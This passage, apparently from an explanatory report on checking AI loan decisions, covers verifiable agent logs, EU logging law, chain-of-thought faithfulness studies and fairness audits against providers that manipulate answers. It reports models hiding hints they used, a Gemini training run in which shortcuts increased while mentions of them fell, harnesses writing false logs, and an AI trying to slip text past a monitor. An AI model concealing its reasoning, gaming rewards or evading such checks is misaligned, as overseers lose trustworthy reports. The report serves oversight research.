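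However, the log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the party that had requested them. Some of those tool calls may never have run, so an auditor cannot assume that a recorded decision was carried out.

Shaw assumed that the system's operators were honest. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the harness itself writes a false record. They made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14, and its hash chain still verified in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

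SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left gaps in its logs even when no one had interfered with them. If a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the resulting logs looked complete. Across all the harnesses and models, Dai and colleagues judged that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, but a reader can't tell which ones.

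### A second writer

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether the records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 85 per cent but also suspected 42 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37 per cent.

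The researchers then added a *second writer*, a program outside the harness that separately records all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness starts and every file it changes. Checking each record against the other reveals what the harness left out and what it made up. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The rate of wrongly accepted records, α, was about 3 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 reading the record alone.

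In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a tool's final output never goes back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions to the rules, it flagged one. They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert text that the comparison would miss. The AI model succeeded only by repeating a genuine sentence. A one-line change to the program then stopped all 50 further attempts.

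Recording the traffic with the model is not enough if the harness also gives the model false results. In 11 runs, Dai and colleagues had a harness report a failed software test to the model as a pass. The model's traffic contained the false result, but the second writer had separately logged that the test program failed, which exposed the change in all 11 runs.

Whoever runs the second writer could still falsify its record, so Dai and colleagues also retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 requests and replies. All matched exactly. In the loan example, the provider's copies would let the regulator check which documents the model received and what it returned. The provider can't know whether an employee opened the file, so the regulator would need a record of that from something like the bank's document system, preferably one that the team behind the loan software cannot edit.

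### What better logs cost

The hash chain itself needs little computing time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A bank that handles 100,000 applications a year, with 20 events each, would store about one gigabyte a year, not counting the applicants' documents.

Outside checkpoints can also be inexpensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A public blockchain is mainly useful when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. A bank and its regulator could instead agree that the bank will send the regulator the latest hash every hour.

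Waiting until each record is safely stored takes longer. In Shaw's system, writing the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision. On a single laptop, one customer organisation could get about 58.5 decisions per second with acceptable delays, though a slower database would lower that limit sharply. That rate is about five million decisions a day, so speed is unlikely to stop a bank from logging its loan decisions this way. However, the agent has to stop working whenever the log is unavailable.

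The second writer in Dai and colleagues' test needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. Their actual version used 2.78 times as much as the records, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every copy.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification, not for loan systems. Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains, outside checkpoints or a second writer, so a bank could comply and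 still have a log that cannot support a claim like the one about emails.

Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system, such as the bank. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for deployers. In both cases the period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Banks must keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires of them.

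None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank that introduces its loan software in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design may never have to keep logs under the Act.

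### How long to keep them

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for the people who need them. An applicant may contest a refusal later than that, and a journalist who suspects discrimination may need several years of decisions to see a pattern. Keeping logs longer is a bigger problem for privacy than for storage. The entries are small, but a log that contains payslips, bank statements and surnames exposes applicants to leaks and misuse for as long as it exists.

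The log can hold less and still settle many claims. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs. In the email case, the gateway needs the attachment's hash but not the attachment. The bank could log the hash of each document its software loaded. The applicant still has her statements, so she could compute their hashes and check whether the software loaded the same files. A hash alone doesn't hide a short entry such as an income, because someone could hash every plausible income and see which one matches. Guda and colleagues' system also replaced personal details with codes before it sent anything to the model. With that arrangement, the provider's copy could serve as a second record without containing the applicants' names.

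If the full contents are necessary, the bank can encrypt each entry with a separate key. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, an auditor who investigates three events gets only the keys to those three. But the keys for each batch come from one batch key, so a court that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. The bank can later make old entries unreadable by destroying the batch key, which leaves the chain of hashes intact. It is uncertain whether this counts as erasure under European data protection law. Once the key is destroyed, nobody can check the contents unless someone has kept a copy that matches the hash.

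## Does an explanation let an outsider check a decision?

The bank's letter gives the applicant one reason for the refusal, that her debt payments take up 46 per cent of her income. Even a complete log would not show whether the debt ratio led to the refusal.

The reason *justifies* the refusal if the debt ratio is right, because the policy then requires a refusal. It *explains* the refusal if the ratio is what made the model refuse. If the model refused because of the applicant's surname and then added up her debts correctly, the reason justifies the refusal but doesn't explain it. If the model refused because it mistook her gym membership for a debt, the reason does explain the refusal, but the ratio is wrong and so can't justify it. The applicant's bank statements are enough to check whether the ratio is right, but not whether it made the model refuse.

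A bank can discriminate even when every reason it gives is correct. Suppose its limit on debt ratios is 40 per cent, and 200 applicants are slightly above it, half of them with foreign surnames. The bank's system makes an exception for 30 of the 100 applicants with local surnames and 5 of the 100 with foreign surnames. The other 165 applicants each get a letter correctly stating that their ratio is above the limit. An outsider can detect the unequal treatment only by looking at the approvals as well.

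### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its readers. This establishes very little, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had three open-weight models analyse code for security flaws. A jury of three AI models, given the code and a reference answer, then graded each analysis and labelled only 4 of the 34 wrong ones as incorrect. According to one analysis, null characters inside a text would make the program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen.

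An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually produced the output. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the answer depend on the stated steps and that no critical cause be missing. The explanation doesn't have to describe every internal computation. They would also like the reasoning to be sound, but they don't strictly require it, because an explanation can accurately report bad reasoning.

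A *predictive* explanation helps a reader predict what the system will do with similar inputs. For example, it might tell the applicant whether she would get the loan after paying off her 150-euro debt. A *monitorable* explanation lets a reader detect the conduct they are watching for, such as the use of surnames, so whether an explanation is monitorable depends on the reader as well as the text.

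Much of the research on these properties concerns *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. An outsider may not get to see these steps. Li and colleagues point out that some providers release only a summary, and that the explanation a customer receives may differ even more from the original reasoning. The bank's letter is an example of such a customer explanation.

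### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't tell from a model's weights why it gave an answer, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether the model mentions it in its explanation. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and when it led them to choose a wrong option, they wrote detailed arguments for that option.

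Reasoning models did somewhat better, but still poorly. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. One kind of hint was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving the answer. When the models used this hint, Claude mentioned it 41 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19 per cent.

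The largest of these tests followed in March 2026. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, about 40 per cent of them graduate-level science questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint. It then answered the question again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint, for example, attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model had changed its answer to the hinted option, and then asked how often the reasoning acknowledged it:

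$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}} .$$

Five of the six hints were added text. They changed the answer in about a third of runs, which gave 10,276 cases to examine. The sixth only reordered the options and rarely had an effect, so Young left it out of the comparison.

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ and OLMo 3.1, which both have 32 billion weights, scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its result in Anthropic's test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies counted different things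 as an acknowledgement.

The applicant would see much less than these figures suggest, because she gets only the final text. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, which may be too strong, since a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer misses what the reasoning said about the hint.

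Some of the switches may have been chance, because each question ran only once without a hint and models can change their answers between identical runs. The hints were always wrong, which may also have affected the results. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, tests with wrong hints make models look more open than they are. A surname that pushes a model towards a refusal the policy requires anyway would resemble a helpful hint, because it leads to the right answer.

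*Lie to Me* leaves out cases in which a hint did not change the model's answer, but *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* includes them. Models kept their answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 per cent of its cases, and many did not mention the cue in those cases either. Leaving out a cue that had no effect is hardly unfaithful, but a reader watching for attempts to influence a model would want to know about it.

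### The score depends on how you mark it

How often reasoning is found to acknowledge a hint depends on the classifier used. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A list of search patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of them. The figure rose to 82.6 per cent when a panel of three AI models also judged the cases in which the patterns found nothing. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent, the figure that *Lie to Me* uses as its main result.

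| Hint | Acknowledged, according to patterns plus panel | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The classifiers disagreed most about the professor hint. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement and Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice. This is mainly because the patterns match any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on it. For example, the reasoning might note that a professor favours B, then work through the chemistry and present that as the reason for choosing B.

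The ranking of the models also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo 3.1 moved from ninth to third. Young does not claim that any of the classifiers is the correct one. A provider could therefore advertise its model as either 99 or 68 per cent faithful based on the same text, and a buyer learns little from comparing two providers' figures unless both used the same classifier.

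*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this whole approach. It argues that a model computes many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account in words has to leave most of them out. An account that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false. This is a fair point about small details, but the hint in these tests changed the answer, so it was not a small detail. If a surname had turned an approval into a refusal and the letter to the applicant left that out, it would hardly matter to the applicant whether the letter was called incomplete or unfaithful.

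### Editing the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. In the loan example, a researcher could stop the model after it has written "46 per cent", change this to "36 per cent" and let it continue. If the model then approves the loan, the refusal depended on that figure. If it still refuses, the refusal may have depended on something else, or the model may have corrected the ratio without writing this down. Barez and colleagues describe such a silent correction, in which a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13.

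Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much a model's answers depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it and inserting mistakes. According to Young's summary of their results, the degree of dependence varied substantially from task to task.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. They interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the final answer from a model's activations, and had another AI model read the reasoning so far and judge whether it indicated an answer yet. On questions that mostly require recall, the interruptions and the probe often revealed the final answer almost from the start, long before the second model could find it in the text. On hard science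 questions, all three methods began near chance and improved roughly together, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

So reasoning about an easy question may be largely for show. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 per cent on the recall questions and 30 per cent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Adding up debts from three months of statements does require step-by-step work, but a model might still lean towards refusal after the first page and write the rest of its reasoning to fit. The letter would look the same whether or not that happened. The applicant and the journalist can't run these tests, because editing or interrupting the reasoning requires control over the model while it works, and probes require access to its internals, which a later section discusses.

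### Predicting other decisions

People often want an explanation so that they know what to expect next time. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measure how well written reasoning serves this purpose. They call the result faithfulness, but it measures what is here called predictive value. Other AI models see one case and the tested model's answer, then guess its answer to a similar case. They guess once without its reasoning on the original case and once with it. If *a* is the share of correct guesses, the score is

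$$\text{gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}} .$$

The gain is the share of wrong guesses that the reasoning removes, so raising correct guesses from 70 to 80 per cent is a gain of 33 per cent. Three small open-weight models scored between 29.8 and 38.4 per cent on seven tasks, such as predicting who has diabetes or earns a high income. Even a perfect predictor would have reached only 64 to 73 per cent, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the method from a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, which also found that written reasoning helps explain what models do.

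An explanation can lose much of its predictive value while its wording stays much the same. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained the models to reason more briefly, the gain fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the answers became less consistent. Before this training, one model diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in only 1 per cent of the others. Its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor, and the gain was 76.7 per cent. After one version of the training, its reasoning still gave raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level, and the gain dropped to 11.8 per cent.

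The model's reasoning on the original case improved guesses on average, but it made them slightly worse, by 2 to 3 percentage points, when the model answered the similar case differently. These are the cases a refused applicant cares about, since she wants to know what would turn the refusal into an approval.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

A reader may be able to detect misconduct even from an explanation that doesn't admit to it. The research organisation METR argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). METR treats written reasoning as a scratchpad that a model needs for complicated work, and asks what a reader can infer from it.

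METR gave three models mathematics problems together with one of 131 clues to the answer. The problems were too hard for the models, so a model that got the answer right must have used the clue. Some clues gave the answer directly, while others took several steps to decipher. With clues that the models could not use without writing things down, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps. METR did not require a model to admit that it used the clue. For example, if a model given the clue "7 + 8 * 2" claims to have dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7, its story is false, but a reader can still follow how it got to 23.

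METR then had OpenAI's o3 read each problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judge whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 3.8 per cent of those that did not. For the claim "the model solved this itself", α is therefore 0.7 per cent and β is 3.8 per cent. These rates are very good, but if only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four out of five flagged runs would still be ones that had not used it.

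Detection stayed at 99 per cent even for clues so simple that the models did not need to reason about them. But these were hard problems, so a correct answer without a proper derivation stands out. If a surname led a model to refuse a loan, however, the model could still cite a correct debt ratio, and a reader would probably find nothing missing. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often. The result is encouraging for someone watching for complicated misconduct such as planned sabotage, but much less so for the journalist.

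In the experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, monitorability also declined less than predictive value did. Models trained to reason briefly usually still acknowledged a user's preferences or a misleading remark in a medical question, because this takes only a sentence. Monitorability declined only when the training shortened the reasoning very heavily.

### When training penalises written reasoning

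A model's written reasoning is useful to a monitor only as long as training does not teach the model to hide things. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) illustrates this risk with a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, such as tailoring a program to the tests it has to pass.

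According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

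If the number of shortcuts had grown by the same 26 per cent, from 100 to 126, the number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor who relied on the model's reasoning would have reported a modest improvement even though the total had risen.

It was a small run, and none of Google's released models came from it. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But the damage may depend on the details. OpenAI had also accidentally graded written reasoning during training, and presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's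 analysis. A model's text alone can't show whether the provider ever rewarded or penalised its reasoning, so an outsider who wants to rely on that reasoning should ask the provider.

### Why one explanation cannot expose a dishonest provider

Nobody deliberately set up the models discussed so far to deceive the reader, but a bank that discriminates on purpose has good reason to give misleading explanations. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and gives a false reason. They prove that a customer who can only access a system remotely and gets a single explanation cannot detect the lie. They also built a working attack that hides the discriminatory features from the customer.

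The loan example shows why. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant because of her surname. It then finds a rule that uses only permitted information and would also have refused her, such as "no loan if debt payments exceed 45 per cent of income", and states that rule in its letter. Such a rule always exists, because the bank can choose it after seeing her file. A bank that really used the rule would have sent her the same letter, so a test that accepts 95 per cent of honest explanations also accepts 95 per cent of these dishonest ones. In the earlier notation, α = 1 − β, which is no better than tossing a weighted coin.

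Comparing two letters can reveal more, because the same rule has to fit both decisions. If the applicant's neighbour got a loan with debt payments of 47 per cent, the rule in her letter can't be the whole truth. If two people have the same permitted information and get different decisions, no fixed rule based on that information fits both. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Position* about language models in general, though they weren't considering dishonest providers. Each of a model's answers may look fine on its own, and only comparing its answers to related inputs reveals a problem such as telling users what they want to hear.

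A model that samples at random may refuse one of two identical applicants by chance, so one contradiction does not prove discrimination. A pattern over many cases is stronger evidence. If 30 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of the other received exceptions among the 200 applicants with ratios just above the limit, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

A careful bank can still avoid contradictions. It could check each new letter against earlier ones, or give reasons vague enough to fit any decision, such as "your overall financial situation". It could also discriminate through permitted information that correlates with surnames, perhaps postcodes. The letters might then all be consistent and even faithful. A regulator could at least rule out vague reasons by requiring each letter to state the limit that applied and the smallest change that would have led to approval.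 Other applicants' decisions could then prove the bank wrong. A refused applicant has only her own letter, but a consumer group could collect hundreds, as long as approved applicants also take part.

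## What can an auditor learn by asking the system questions?

A consumer group may need hundreds of letters to catch a bank that gives false reasons. A regulator can work faster by writing the applications herself, sending them to the bank's system and counting the decisions. This is an *audit*, an independent examination against stated criteria. Here the auditor has only black-box access, which means she sees the decisions but not the system's weights or logs.

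### What honest answers establish

Assume first that the bank treats the regulator's questions exactly like its customers' applications. She draws 3,000 test applications at random from the kinds the bank receives and compares each decision with the written policy. None of them breaks it. If the system broke the policy in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent tests would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

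$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx 0.001 .$$

She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.16 per cent. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a bank with 100,000 applications a year could still make 100 wrong decisions.

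In this audit, the rate of wrongly accepted claims (α) is 5 per cent, but the rate of wrongly rejected claims (β) can be much higher. A system that fails in 0.01 per cent of cases, a tenth of the rate the regulator allows, would still show at least one failure in 26 per cent of such audits.

The calculation requires independent tests. If the regulator sends one set of bank statements under 3,000 different names, she learns a lot about how the system responds to names but very little about how it adds up debts. The bound also covers only inputs like those she tested. If 30 of the 3,000 applicants are self-employed, the bound for self-employed people is almost 10 per cent. If none are, the audit provides no evidence about them.

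### Measuring a gap between groups

The journalist suspects that the bank treats people with foreign surnames worse, which no single decision can show. A common measure is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$d=\Pr(\text{approve}\mid\text{group 1})-\Pr(\text{approve}\mid\text{group 0}).$$

If the system approves 120 of 200 applicants with local surnames and 98 of 200 with foreign surnames, the approval rates are 60 and 49 per cent, a gap of 11 percentage points. An auditor sets a tolerance in advance, say 10 points, and fails the bank if the gap is larger.

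The measure is popular partly because the auditor doesn't need to know which decisions were right. That also means a gap does not prove discrimination, since one group may have more debts. An auditor can avoid this problem by submitting pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the surname.

Chance also limits what the audit can show. With two separate random samples of 200 people each and approval rates near one half, the measured gap can easily be off by 0.10. Measuring it to within 0.01 would take about 38,000 questions.

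### When the provider changes its answers

Regulators usually have to announce an audit, and providers can often recognise one anyway. A dishonest provider could then give the auditor different answers from those it gives its customers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers it would have to change. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group in the audit, so changes in the smaller group count most. To bring a gap d down to the tolerance ε, the provider must change at least

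$$m=(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, rounded up, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. In the example, the bank has to hide 0.01 and each group has 200 applicants, so two changed answers are enough. If the bank approves two more applicants with foreign surnames, their rate becomes 50 per cent, the gap is 0.10 and the bank passes.

This matters less when a bank's gap is close to the limit. An audit of 400 questions can't distinguish a gap of 0.11 from one of 0.10, so such a bank might have passed by luck anyway. Hiding a gap of 0.30 would take 40 changed answers, and that many are much easier to detect.

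To detect them, the auditor can include *check questions*, for which she already knows the system's real answer from another source. If any reply differs from that answer, she has caught the provider. With n questions in total, m changed answers and k check questions, Godinot and colleagues put the probability of detection at

$$1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k},$$

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check question. With 400 questions, 50 of them undetectable check questions (q = 1), the auditor catches two changed answers with a probability of 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. With 40 changed answers, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent.

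| Amount of the gap to hide | Changes needed, groups of 200 and 200 | Chance of detection | Changes needed, groups of 360 and 40 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 22% | 1 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 72% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 92% | 4 | 39% |
| 0.20 | 40 | 99.5% | 8 | 64% |

An auditor who can choose her questions should therefore ask about equal numbers of people from each group, even if the bank has far fewer customers in one group.

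The formula assumes that an honest system always gives the same answer to the same question, but language models often don't. If 1 per cent of an honest bank's decisions change between runs, at least one of the 50 check questions will show a mismatch about 39 per cent of the time. The auditor would have to tolerate a few mismatches or ask each check question several times, which would make small manipulations even harder to detect.

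### Meta's ad library

A well-documented case of a company preparing for a regulator's queries involves a search tool rather than an AI model. Meta runs a public library where anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal Meta documents reported in a December 2025 Reuters investigation, included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Japanese regulators used the library in 2024 as a simple test of how well Meta was dealing with scam advertisements.

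Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, the searches found none for four days in a row. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing. Meta then used the approach in other countries. Interaksyon's version of the article, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), quotes a document describing a keyword list for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

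Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The deletions protected some users, and the regulators' search results were accurate. But the results no longer fairly represented the remaining advertisements, because Meta had removed scams more thoroughly from the ones that regulators were likely to see. According to the documents, the purpose was to make such content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. The regulators would have got a better estimate by using new search terms or sampling the advertisements that ordinary users saw.

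### When the provider changes the system after the audit

A provider can also answer every question truthfully and then change its system once the auditor has left. The auditor has some protection if she can repeat her questions later, because the new system must then give the same answers. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how an auditor should choose her questions under this rule, assuming she knows which family of models the provider uses.

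If the system's rule belongs to a simple family, a few well-chosen questions can identify it exactly. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose debt ratio is above some whole-number percentage, but the auditor doesn't know which. She can find the limit in at most seven questions by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. After that, the bank can't change any decision without changing the limit, and she could detect that by repeating her last questions.

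This advantage disappears when the model is flexible enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a model that can *fit any labelling*, meaning that it can produce any combination of approvals and refusals for any set of applicants. The answer to one question then reveals nothing about the answer to any other, so it makes no difference how cleverly the auditor chooses. They prove that no strategy beats random sampling with the right number of people from each group. After the audit, the range of gaps the provider could still have is

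$$2-(\text{audited share of group 1})-(\text{audited share of group 0}).$$

Before the auditor asks any questions, the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Auditing a tenth of each group reduces the range only to 1.8.

The 2024 paper also tested four kinds of model on data about students, defendants and incomes, auditing a tenth of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left the provider very little room to change the gap. More flexible models generally left more, and on the student and income data some came close to the theoretical maximum. A large language model is far more flexible than any of these, so the discouraging result probably applies to the bank's system.

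Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a provider can always add after an audit with a limited number of questions:

$$\text{possible rise in the gap}\ \ge\ \frac{N-B}{s_{\max}} .$$

N is the number of people for whom a changed decision would widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor can ask about, and s_max is the size of the larger group. If B is larger than N, the bound is zero.

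Suppose the bank approves 300 of 500 applicants with local surnames and 200 of 500 with foreign surnames. The gap in approval rates is 0.2. It would widen if the bank approved any of the 200 refused applicants in the first group or refused any of the 200 approved applicants in the second, so N is 400. An auditor with 100 questions can fix at most 100 of these decisions. The bank can change the other 300, and each change widens the gap by 1/500, so the gap can rise by 300/500 = 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

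This result applies when the auditor asks only about those 400 people. If she instead picks 100 applicants at random, only about 40 will be among the 400, and the possible rise is about 0.72. The random sample is better for measuring the current gap but worse for preventing a later one.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that the provider can use a model that fits any labelling, so that only the audited answers restrict it. The bound also assumes that the auditor checks only once, and that the provider wants to widen the gap as far as possible, whatever this does to its profits. A real bank would lose good customers by refusing almost everyone with a foreign surname. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary statistical models and small neural networks, the gap widened by much less than the bound allows. For a simple model that predicted reoffending,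 about 50 questions were enough to keep the increase very small. The bound therefore shows what an auditor can't rule out with questions alone, but it is little help in predicting what banks will do.

The auditor could return later and use the methods for detecting a substituted model, but an updated model is not necessarily less fair, so she would have to measure the gap again. Repeated audits at unpredictable times would help more, because any change would have to pass the next audit.

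### Knowledge that the provider doesn't have

An auditor is better placed if she already knows roughly what the answers should look like. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects cases with known correct answers from independent sources. She then checks whether the provider's answers are fair and about as accurate as a good model's. A provider that changes many answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes, which may reveal the changes.

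This works only if the auditor keeps her cases secret. If the provider knows what she expects, it can choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the provider can always do this when the auditor relies on public knowledge, such as a public dataset, as long as some set of answers meets both standards. If no set did, the auditor could conclude the provider was unfair without asking it anything.

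Secret knowledge has limits too. In experiments with US census data and photos of celebrities, providers could often conceal a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on how many mistakes the auditor tolerated. Asking more questions helped in only one of the four settings shown, recognising whether someone was smiling, where the concealable gap shrank towards zero as the number of questions rose to 5,000. In the other three, providers could still conceal some of the gap. Good models agree closely on who is smiling, so the auditor can be strict. Even good models make more mistakes when predicting who has a job, so an equally strict auditor would also fail honest providers.

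The loan example includes both kinds of task. The written policy gives a definite answer once someone has added up the debts, so the regulator can prepare a secret set of files and insist on nearly perfect results. If the bank also predicts who will repay, she has to allow many more errors in those predictions, because even good ones are often wrong.

The auditor's own cases can also contain the unfairness she is looking for. If she takes them from another bank's past decisions and that bank discriminated too, a biased system will look accurate. If her cases instead show no gap at all, then in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' model the test has no chance of detecting a provider that changes its answers just enough to look fair, because those changes don't move the answers further from what she expects.

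### Hiding the questions

Another approach is to stop the provider from learning which answers count. The 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a long list of cases, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider records its system's decision on every case and gives the auditor a commitment, so it can't alter the decisions later.
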